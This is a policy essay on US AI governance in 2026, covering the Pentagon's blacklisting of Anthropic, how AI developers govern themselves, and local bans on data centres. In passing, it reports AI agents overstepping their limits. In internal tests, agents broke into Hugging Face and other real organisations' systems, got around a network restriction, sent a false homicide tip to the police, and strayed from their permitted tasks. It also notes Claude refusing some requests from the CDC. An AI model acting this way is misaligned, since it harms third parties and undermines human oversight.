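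In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

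On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise Hegseth would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

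Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on 3 March. The next day his under-secretary, Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here".

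### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August, and the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| Question | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Appeals court majority, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A 2010 provision on military procurement, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
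| What else was at issue? | Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | Nothing beyond the designation and its effects on Pentagon systems and contracts |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because an open refusal is not sabotage | Yes, because its restrictions might make a system fail |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
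| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it needed notice and a chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to object |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. In 2010 Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. In the 2018 law, it instead wrote "any person", which gives the government more room to designate an American company that is not working for an enemy.

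The judges also saw the technology differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The two restrictions were only promises in a contract. She also considered Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

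The Washington majority was more worried about how Anthropic trains its models. According to MeriTalk, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. He added that restrictions in the model had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. Judge Neomi Rao joined his opinion. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority as fearing "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

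Both descriptions of the technology could be true. Anthropic may be unable to change the model the Pentagon already has but able to build its restrictions into the next one. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Those tests would probably catch frequent refusals but might miss one that appeared only in an unusual battle.

The judges disagreed most sharply about motive. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen, and that officials kept discussing work with the company on its Mythos model. She thought people who really feared sabotage would not do that. Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, rejecting only the argument that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers, according to Mondaq. The appeals court had been reluctant to interfere from the start,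 and in April it refused to suspend the designation after weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military supplies during an active conflict.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats like sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not been thinking of an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor in Anthropic's position must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

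This seems the strongest objection to the majority's decision. Any supplier that insists on a limit creates some risk that its product will not do what the military wants. If that risk is enough for a designation, the public can learn little from the label about whether the supplier is dangerous. The majority's best answer is that a refusal built into software can appear without warning during an operation, whereas a limit in an ordinary contract cannot stop a weapon from firing.

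After the two rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and contract work, while the wider bans remained blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Military command and the right to refuse

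Hegseth was defending the sound principle that in a democracy, elected leaders and their appointees command the armed forces, and company executives have no mandate to do so. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time whenever they wanted an exception to one of its restrictions. If that account is right, a private firm could have had a say during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage restrictions, and Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

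Anthropic's principle is sound too. A company that declines to sell its product for some purpose is not commanding anyone, particularly if the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to one. If officials could ruin any firm that refused, a supplier's refusal would no longer be a useful check on the state.

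These principles are compatible as long as the Pentagon may drop Claude and Anthropic may decline the contract. The difficulty is how far the exclusion extends. Keeping Claude out of weapons systems is an ordinary choice of supplier. Forbidding a contractor to use it for unrelated commercial work looks like punishment, and the government conceded in court that Hegseth had no power to do that. A contractor that uses Claude to write software for the Pentagon is a harder case, because the software could contain Claude's mistakes.

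Neither side should make the final decision on how much surveillance Americans must accept. "All lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and if the law is out of date, Congress can change it. But a company and a department bargained over the question largely in private. On 5 June Trump also directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, according to Chatham House, so the next supplier will have less room to bargain.

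### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration returned to voluntary methods in the autumn. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe the accord as a basic framework for self-regulation that depends on the public trusting the companies to regulate themselves.

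An external auditor might detect problems that a company has missed or hidden. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could ignore the auditor, and the government would need another legal basis to make the company act. The six signatories also don't include every company that could build a dangerous system.

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force in early October. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that one of its AI systems had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and the Force added that this process "is not optional".

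It is hard to see what would make reporting compulsory. The June order contains no duty to report, and the accord is voluntary. Prosecutors can already charge people who break into computers, but that is different from punishing a company for failing to report an incident. The Fable ban showed that officials can hurt a developer badly without a specific rule, so companies will probably comply anyway. If they do, the government will learn of more incidents, but companies won't know exactly what they must report or have a clear way to challenge a demand they think unreasonable.

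### Congress and the November elections

Congress could replace these arrangements with a law. The AI Civil Rights Act would require developers to evaluate certain models before using or releasing them, and a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules for transparency and security testing. The GUARD Act would keep AI companions away from children. Congress is also considering drafts from the companies and arguing over whether a federal law should override state laws.

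Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They argue that officials keep building on old statutes meant for other industries, the way programmers pile quick fixes onto bad code, and that each addition makes the next one harder. A permanent agency could publish its standards and hear appeals, which would answer many of the complaints about June. But it would need time to hire people who understand the models, and it could become too close to the companies.

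The congressional elections of 3 November had not changed the law by early December, when Ramzanali and Lenhart were still calling for Congress to act. The members elected in November take office on 3 January 2027. The elections also left the executive in place. Voters cannot remove Lutnick or Hegseth, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so they can express a view of these decisions only by voting for or against his party's candidates.

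The new Congress will be able to hold hearings on private letters and secret evaluations. Taking back powers that earlier Congresses gave the executive, such as its export powers, is much harder. Congress granted the export powers by ordinary legislation, but a president who wants to keep them can veto a bill revoking them, and overriding the veto requires two thirds of both houses. This complicates Dahl's distinction between permanent guardians and officials whose powers elected politicians can revoke.

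Congress has more leverage through the budget. The export bureau wants its enforcement budget raised from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, has already asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead. Either house alone could block the increase. Blocking it would be a crude way to restrain the bureau, because the bureau also polices sales of military technology to hostile countries.

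## Observed inside companies: how AI developers govern themselves

While Congress, the courts and the president argued over the government's powers in 2026, AI developers kept deciding for themselves whether to start a training run or release a model. Founders, directors, investors and safety staff can all object to these decisions, but far fewer of them can stop one. OpenAI's board learned the limits of its own power in 2023, when it fired chief executive Sam Altman and he returned within days.

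### The board that dismissed a chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later set up a company to raise money. The charity's board controlled the company, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote on that board. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many of these employees owned shares they were about to sell at a high price. Altman returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

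The directors had undisputed legal authority to dismiss Altman but little control over him, because they could not run the company without its staff. They might have kept more of the staff's support if they had explained the decision. The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous technology, because a law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Still, a board that wanted to stop a promising training run would probably face opposition from the same employees and investors.

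### Who appoints and removes whom

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company's shares and the right to appoint and replace all of the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. But the foundation's directors choose their own successors, and when the arrangement began, nearly all of them also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose.

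Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. The trust can appoint and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic designed it to eventually choose a majority of the board. However, if enough shareholders agree, they can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so they could remove this check if it cost them too much.

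Both arrangements give power to people who are supposed to care about more than profit. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes, so he can replace any director who tries to overrule him. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders also hold a majority of the votes. None of these boards answers to the public, and at Meta and Alphabet the other shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

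Investors can also make it expensive to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. If the company had to pay that evenly over ten years, it would owe about $1 billion a week, whether or not it was training anything. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has also pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public-benefit fund. The pledge affects who gets the money but does not obviously give anyone new the power to stop a model.

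Safety staff can warn their managers, speak publicly or resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the developers were gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger stayed, though he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Both got a lot of attention, but neither could halt a training run. Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want something closer to this, with protection for junior staff who object to a decision before the company makes it.

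### A pledge withdrawn and training paused

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the two-developer game, in which a developer that pauses alone gets the worst result. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such a developer could lose years of work without making the world safer. But a promise that lapses when rivals are close gives no protection in a tight race, when developers are most tempted to neglect safety.

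OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not understand it until July. By then, agents in its internal tests had already attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. At about one test in 35,000, such cases are rare enough for engineers to miss unless they look for them.

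| When in 2026 | What stopped | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A government order |
| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic paused some of its riskier training and outside tests of hacking ability | The discovery of its own models' break-ins |
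| September | OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools | An agent had got around a network restriction during training |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep within its permitted tasks |

Only the June shutdown followed a direct order. The other stops were voluntary in the sense that nobody used legal power to demand them, if anyone had it. But most came after something had gone wrong, and sometimes after another company had suffered for it. The best example of a company acting on a warning before release is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. Even then, OpenAI had just had several embarrassing months and the EU's AI Office had begun sending developers formal questions, so it is hard to separate caution from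 outside pressure.

These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop while its rivals continue, which the simplest version of the race game rules out, but they were fairly minor setbacks. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, on 3 September. A two-week delay is weak evidence of whether the company would give up its lead.

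### Three questions for a developer

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that every developer publicly answer three questions. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check the results? Each answer needs a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A company may also admit that it has never tested a stop.

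OpenAI can now partly answer the first question, because it has used its power to stop training. Nobody has seen whether the foundation's safety committee could stop a run that Altman wanted to continue. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also like companies to count the decisions they changed after someone objected. That count is arguably a better sign of control than the number of shutdowns, because a company with good internal criticism may rarely need a shutdown.

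Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had described anyone outside the company with the power to stop anything. Officials did stop Anthropic's models in June, but they had to improvise by using export law.

The third question is how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish both figures. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and a single team needs five months to review each one. The first review ends five months after the model is ready, and the delay grows by a month with each later model. The review of the fourth model therefore ends eight months after that model is ready, just as the company finishes the sixth. A second team would keep the delay at five months, but the company would still finish each new model before the review of the previous one ended.

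Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat the two durations as a measure of safety, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts the next model before it has dealt with the unanswered questions about the last. They want each company to state in advance what it must finish before taking the next step. The two months between OpenAI's first signs of trouble and its audit show how review debt can build up even when the people checking have full access.

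### Fifty older ways to say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues support these ideas with a list of fifty older mechanisms, including juries, quarantine and the recall of faulty cars. They tagged each mechanism with the question or proposal it illustrates and ranked the list by how familiar they thought readers would find it. In one, the Trial of the Pyx, outsiders have tested the Royal Mint's coins for more than seven centuries so that the Mint is not the only judge of its own work. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. A single AI developer could therefore make a useful start by publishing its answers.

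The list is a good source of ideas but weak evidence for that conclusion. The tags record what each mechanism illustrates, not how it began or whether it worked. One entry, Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, is a myth. Some mechanisms clearly needed agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty before they inspected each other's missile sites, and modern bank capital rules came out of international negotiations.

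Rosenbacke and colleagues also chose examples because the examples fitted their idea, so the list has the same selection bias as the famous historical cases and cannot show how often a lone first step succeeds. They call the examples illustrations and say they do not prove the arrangements would work for AI. The examples include failures, such as the auditor that approved Enron's accounts. The researchers also disclose that three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies adopted the idea.

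### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", though not to stop training models. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement, including with authoritarian countries. He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

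Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. The evaluators would have much the same access as employees and could check whether the company trains and tests its models the way it claims to, and report incidents.

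This would improve on the reports that developers publish now. Amodei admitted that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) cites this remark as support for the view that a long report is not necessarily complete. An evaluator who can walk around the building may notice what the company left out. They might also have asked about the strange traffic in May, though OpenAI's own engineers had full access and missed its importance.

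Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because the bank cannot stop the supervisor's pay, both sides know in advance how a warning becomes an order, and the supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend. They find none of this in Anthropic's plan. They propose instead a pooled fund, financed by all participating developers, and a contract that lets a supervisor halt certain actions. They concede that a developer could withdraw from the contract if a stop threatened years of work, and they expect a lasting system to need a law.

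### A regulator that the industry pays for

Two months earlier Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members, the brokerage firms that fund it. A federal agency supervises FINRA.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that developers at first voluntarily submit models to a review body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need expensive computers and would compete with developers for staff. Its board would include independent experts. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis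 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, which no company can arrange alone, if the dangers grew.

People often accuse large companies of supporting rules that only large companies can afford. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* notes that Hassabis avoids this charge by exempting start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier. The exemption does not address the risk that the proposed testing body will go easy on the companies that fund it. The developers would help design the first tests, though Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

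*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's gentler proposal for a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. A developer would certify for itself that a much more capable model was ready for release. Auditors would check each year, at first mainly for whether the company had followed its own stated process, so a company could pass by following a weak one.

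### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) states that private companies should not decide the pace of AI alone. It asks Congress to turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that already tests models, into a permanent body with more money and staff. Developers would eventually have to submit their most capable models to CAISI for evaluation before release. Each large developer would also hire an independent auditor every year.

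But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty, so an industry that disliked scrutiny might prefer an underfunded CAISI. OpenAI justifies CAISI's limited role by arguing that a new institution needs time to become competent, and that several evaluators are better than one gatekeeper. The proposal would keep companies liable for severe harm and penalize those that broke their reporting duties. OpenAI also wants the federal law to displace state laws on the same risks.

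The July incident exposes a gap in the plan. OpenAI proposed that companies report serious incidents "involving deployed models", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being trained and tested internally. A review before release would also have come too late. The blueprint calls for periodic outside assessments of powerful systems that a company uses internally, which might have caught the problem if assessors had visited at the right time.

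### Anthropic's draft law

In June Amodei had asked for more than OpenAI did. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the aviation regulator inspects aircraft before they fly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that on 16 October Politico published details of a bill Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress, and that the company confirmed it the same day.

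Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to review each large developer regularly. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

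The judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no known incident has done that much harm. The judge could act before the harm occurred, but proving that a disaster is imminent may be almost as difficult. The 72 hours would start only after someone understood what was happening, and OpenAI needed two months to understand what its agents were doing.

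The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety. He thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to restrain the industry. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the House of Representatives, which would let the government halt dangerous deployments and write detailed rules. In defence of the weaker powers, he said that someone who cares about safety might still not trust the executive with an emergency switch, because a president could use it against a company he dislikes.

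Anthropic had good reason to worry about that after June. A judge would at least make officials show their evidence, which they did not do when they banned Fable 5. Courts can hear urgent requests within days, so the high threshold is the harder obstacle. Anthropic could have kept the requirement for a judge and proposed a lower threshold for a short suspension. When the draft became public, an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill followed the framework the company had published in June and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

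The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. The bill's critics dispute whether it is strong enough.

### Who pays the checker

| Proposal | Who pays the checker | Who can act on a bad result |
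|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No independent source of money | The company, though evaluators can report |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | A pooled fund from the developers | The supervisor, for a published list of actions |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the industry | At first the developer, later the body |
| Google's regulatory organisation | The industry | Mainly the developer, which certifies its own models |
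| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer pays its auditor, taxpayers pay CAISI | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

Meta is not in the table because it rejects review before release. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Zuckerberg would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continued, and that he thinks even a month's delay could lose America its lead.

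*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, points out that Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted. The other companies would also be subject to their own plans. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, states his objection in the title of his Brookings Institution article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want civil society and the people AI affects to help shape the rules, which none of the company plans makes central.

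Companies usually reply that laws take too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He favors pursuing voluntary standards alongside legislation. City Journal, an American conservative magazine, goes further and considers self-regulation the most promising way to get sensible rules. Developers know more about their models than most officials do. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks wrong. A company that is willing but not required to do so can change its mind, as Anthropic did about its pledge to pause.

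Anthropic's draft makes an auditor's payment independent of the result, but this only partly protects the auditor, because a strict one could still lose the client the following year. Anthropic's June framework proposed a better approach, assigning assessors at random. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested something similar in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

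The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. Smoke is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. But a developer could adopt all these changes without waiting for Congress, by paying into a fund it does not control and accepting whichever qualified evaluator the fund sends.

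## Observed locally: towns and states that restrict AI

American towns and states have been making rules on AI without waiting for Congress or AI companies to act. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the National Law Review (2026) counts 40 votes for restriction. Other trackers give slightly different totals, but they agree that only one town voted against restriction. A few states have also passed laws on AI developers, which will probably affect what AI systems can do more than the local measures will.

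### What the towns voted on

Ohio had 21 of the measures, more than any other state. Eleven were bans, which passed with about 73 per cent of the vote on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Many of the bans apply only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, roughly what 20,000 American homes use.

Other places restricted data centres in different ways. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that covers at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day, as Hafeez reports in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers*. Voters in Wilmington rejected four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres on particular sites. In Kansas, one measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000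 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it early, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Some towns adopted only a short pause, often 180 days, to give officials time to write rules.

Critics of the 25-megawatt limit say it has no clear technical basis and is hard to measure. A developer might also stay under the limit by building several smaller data centres side by side. Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled a vote for 15 December on a ban that would close this loophole by counting their combined demand.

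Residents rather than officials started more than half of the November measures, according to the news site Capital B. In Ohio, a volunteer group called Conserve Ohio worked on ten amendments to city charters. A charter is a city's basic law, so the council cannot simply repeal the ban at its next meeting. This protects the ban from lobbying, but it also makes a mistake harder to correct, and Collingridge argued that decisions about technology should be easy to correct.

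Conserve Ohio wants to write a 25-megawatt limit on data centres into the state constitution. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that it had about 150,000 signatures in mid-November. It will probably need more than 459,000, because the requirement is a tenth of the votes in the last election for governor, and turnout was unusually high. A statewide ban would be democratic but centralised, since it would stop a town from accepting a large data centre that its residents wanted.

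Voters also punished officials. Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, after they approved a Meta data centre, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. In Hermantown, Minnesota, a councillor lost his seat days after the council moved a Google-backed project forward. La Nación's *Voter turnout spiked in Minnesota communities linked to hyperscale data centers* (2026) adds that some Minnesota cities had signed nondisclosure agreements about such projects. Officials who sign these agreements can't fully explain their decisions to voters.

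Voters' reasons were mostly local. Isabel Nissley, a reporter interviewed in WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), linked the Ohio results mainly to rising electricity bills, and also to noise, pollution, water and secrecy. The votes are therefore weak evidence about whether people want to stop AI development itself.

### Two towns that sided with a data centre

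The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Its measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large new projects of any kind, so the vote was not directly on data centres. About 325 people voted against it and 105 for it, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Business Insider. The measure would not have affected the data centre Applied Digital was already building there, but a councilman thought it might have led the company to remove its site from the town's limits, which would have cost the town tax revenue (The Straits Times' *US midterms*).

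On 1 December, about 65 per cent of voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that Serverfarm is building. According to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026), only about 1,006 people voted. The city does not have to repay the bonds, but the deal cuts the project's property tax by 65 per cent for 30 years. Debra Hobbs, who had helped force the referendum, thought Serverfarm's spending in the town, including $150,000 for the schools, had won people over. She also said many residents had not heard of the project until construction began.

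McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that the Clarksville vote was about financing, not directly about whether to build. In both towns the builders had started before anyone voted, and in Harwood work had begun 21 days after the announcement. A refusal might therefore have cost the town money without getting rid of the building. Two small towns don't prove much, but they fit Collingridge's warning that objecting late is costly.

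Hollis, Maine, scheduled a vote for 8 December on a 180-day pause on new or expanded data centres. The pause would cover those with at least 2,500 square feet of data-centre space, about the size of a large house.

### How much the bans delay

Most of these restrictions apply only to future projects. A developer who has valid permits, or has spent heavily relying on them, often has a vested right to finish under the old rules, though the details vary by state. In Ohio, projects that have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead.

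A widely repeated claim is that more than 300 local data-centre bans have delayed only three projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) took it from a post on X by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data-centre construction. The firm compared each restriction with the records of individual projects. It found about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with local moratoriums and expected about 1.5 gigawatts of it to be late. New York State's own pause added 0.8 gigawatts, for a total of 2.3.

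SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to start operating in the United States in 2027. The delays therefore equal about 6 per cent of that amount, and those caused by local bans alone about 4 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* later repeated the 2.3 gigawatt figure as if local bans had caused all the delays.

The audit came before the November votes and leaves out a pause in Texas. The forecast of 38 gigawatts may also be too high. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (2026) cites another firm, SynMax, which expects completions in the low twenties, mainly because developers cannot get enough electricity. The same delays would equal about a tenth of 22 gigawatts.

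Counts of local data center bans differ. In August, the law firm McGuireWoods counted just over 100 local governments with bans or restrictions (*State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026). But Ohio alone had 125 local moratoriums before its November votes, according to Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026).

By contrast, the research group Data Center Watch found that local opposition had blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Both findings could be true. Opponents can defeat a project without a moratorium, for example by persuading a council to refuse it, and a developer who loses one site may build on another. Data Center Watch counted lost or delayed projects, while SemiAnalysis examined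 how much later the country's capacity would arrive.

SemiAnalysis gives several reasons why moratoriums fail to stop the projects they target. They usually freeze new applications without cancelling old approvals, and a short one may expire before a project needs its next permit. Google's site in Michigan already had the right zoning. The moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, doesn't apply to SpaceX's planned site because the city removed that land from its limits. A moratorium in a Pennsylvania township did work, and the township had adopted it before the developer NorthPoint applied for permission. NorthPoint now expects no local decision until next year, but it has not given up.

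### Moving the building

If a town refuses a data centre, the developer may build it in a neighbouring town instead. Harwood's mayor said he had signed a nondisclosure agreement and acted quickly because the project would otherwise have gone to nearby Fargo. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may also respond to a ban by moving to a neighbouring state with weaker protections.

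Suppose a hundred towns have suitable sites and developers need twenty of them. If sixty towns refuse, the developers can still build all twenty, though perhaps in less convenient places. If ninety refuse, only ten sites are left. So local bans might have almost no effect on the national total for a long time and then quite a large one. SemiAnalysis thinks bans would have to become much more widespread and restrictive to slow construction nationally.

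A town can control where a data centre is built but not what a developer trains in it. Trenton banned large data centres with 80 per cent of the vote, but its residents will face the same risks from a model trained in Texas as everyone else. The ban can still achieve what residents wanted if their main aim was to avoid noise and higher bills.

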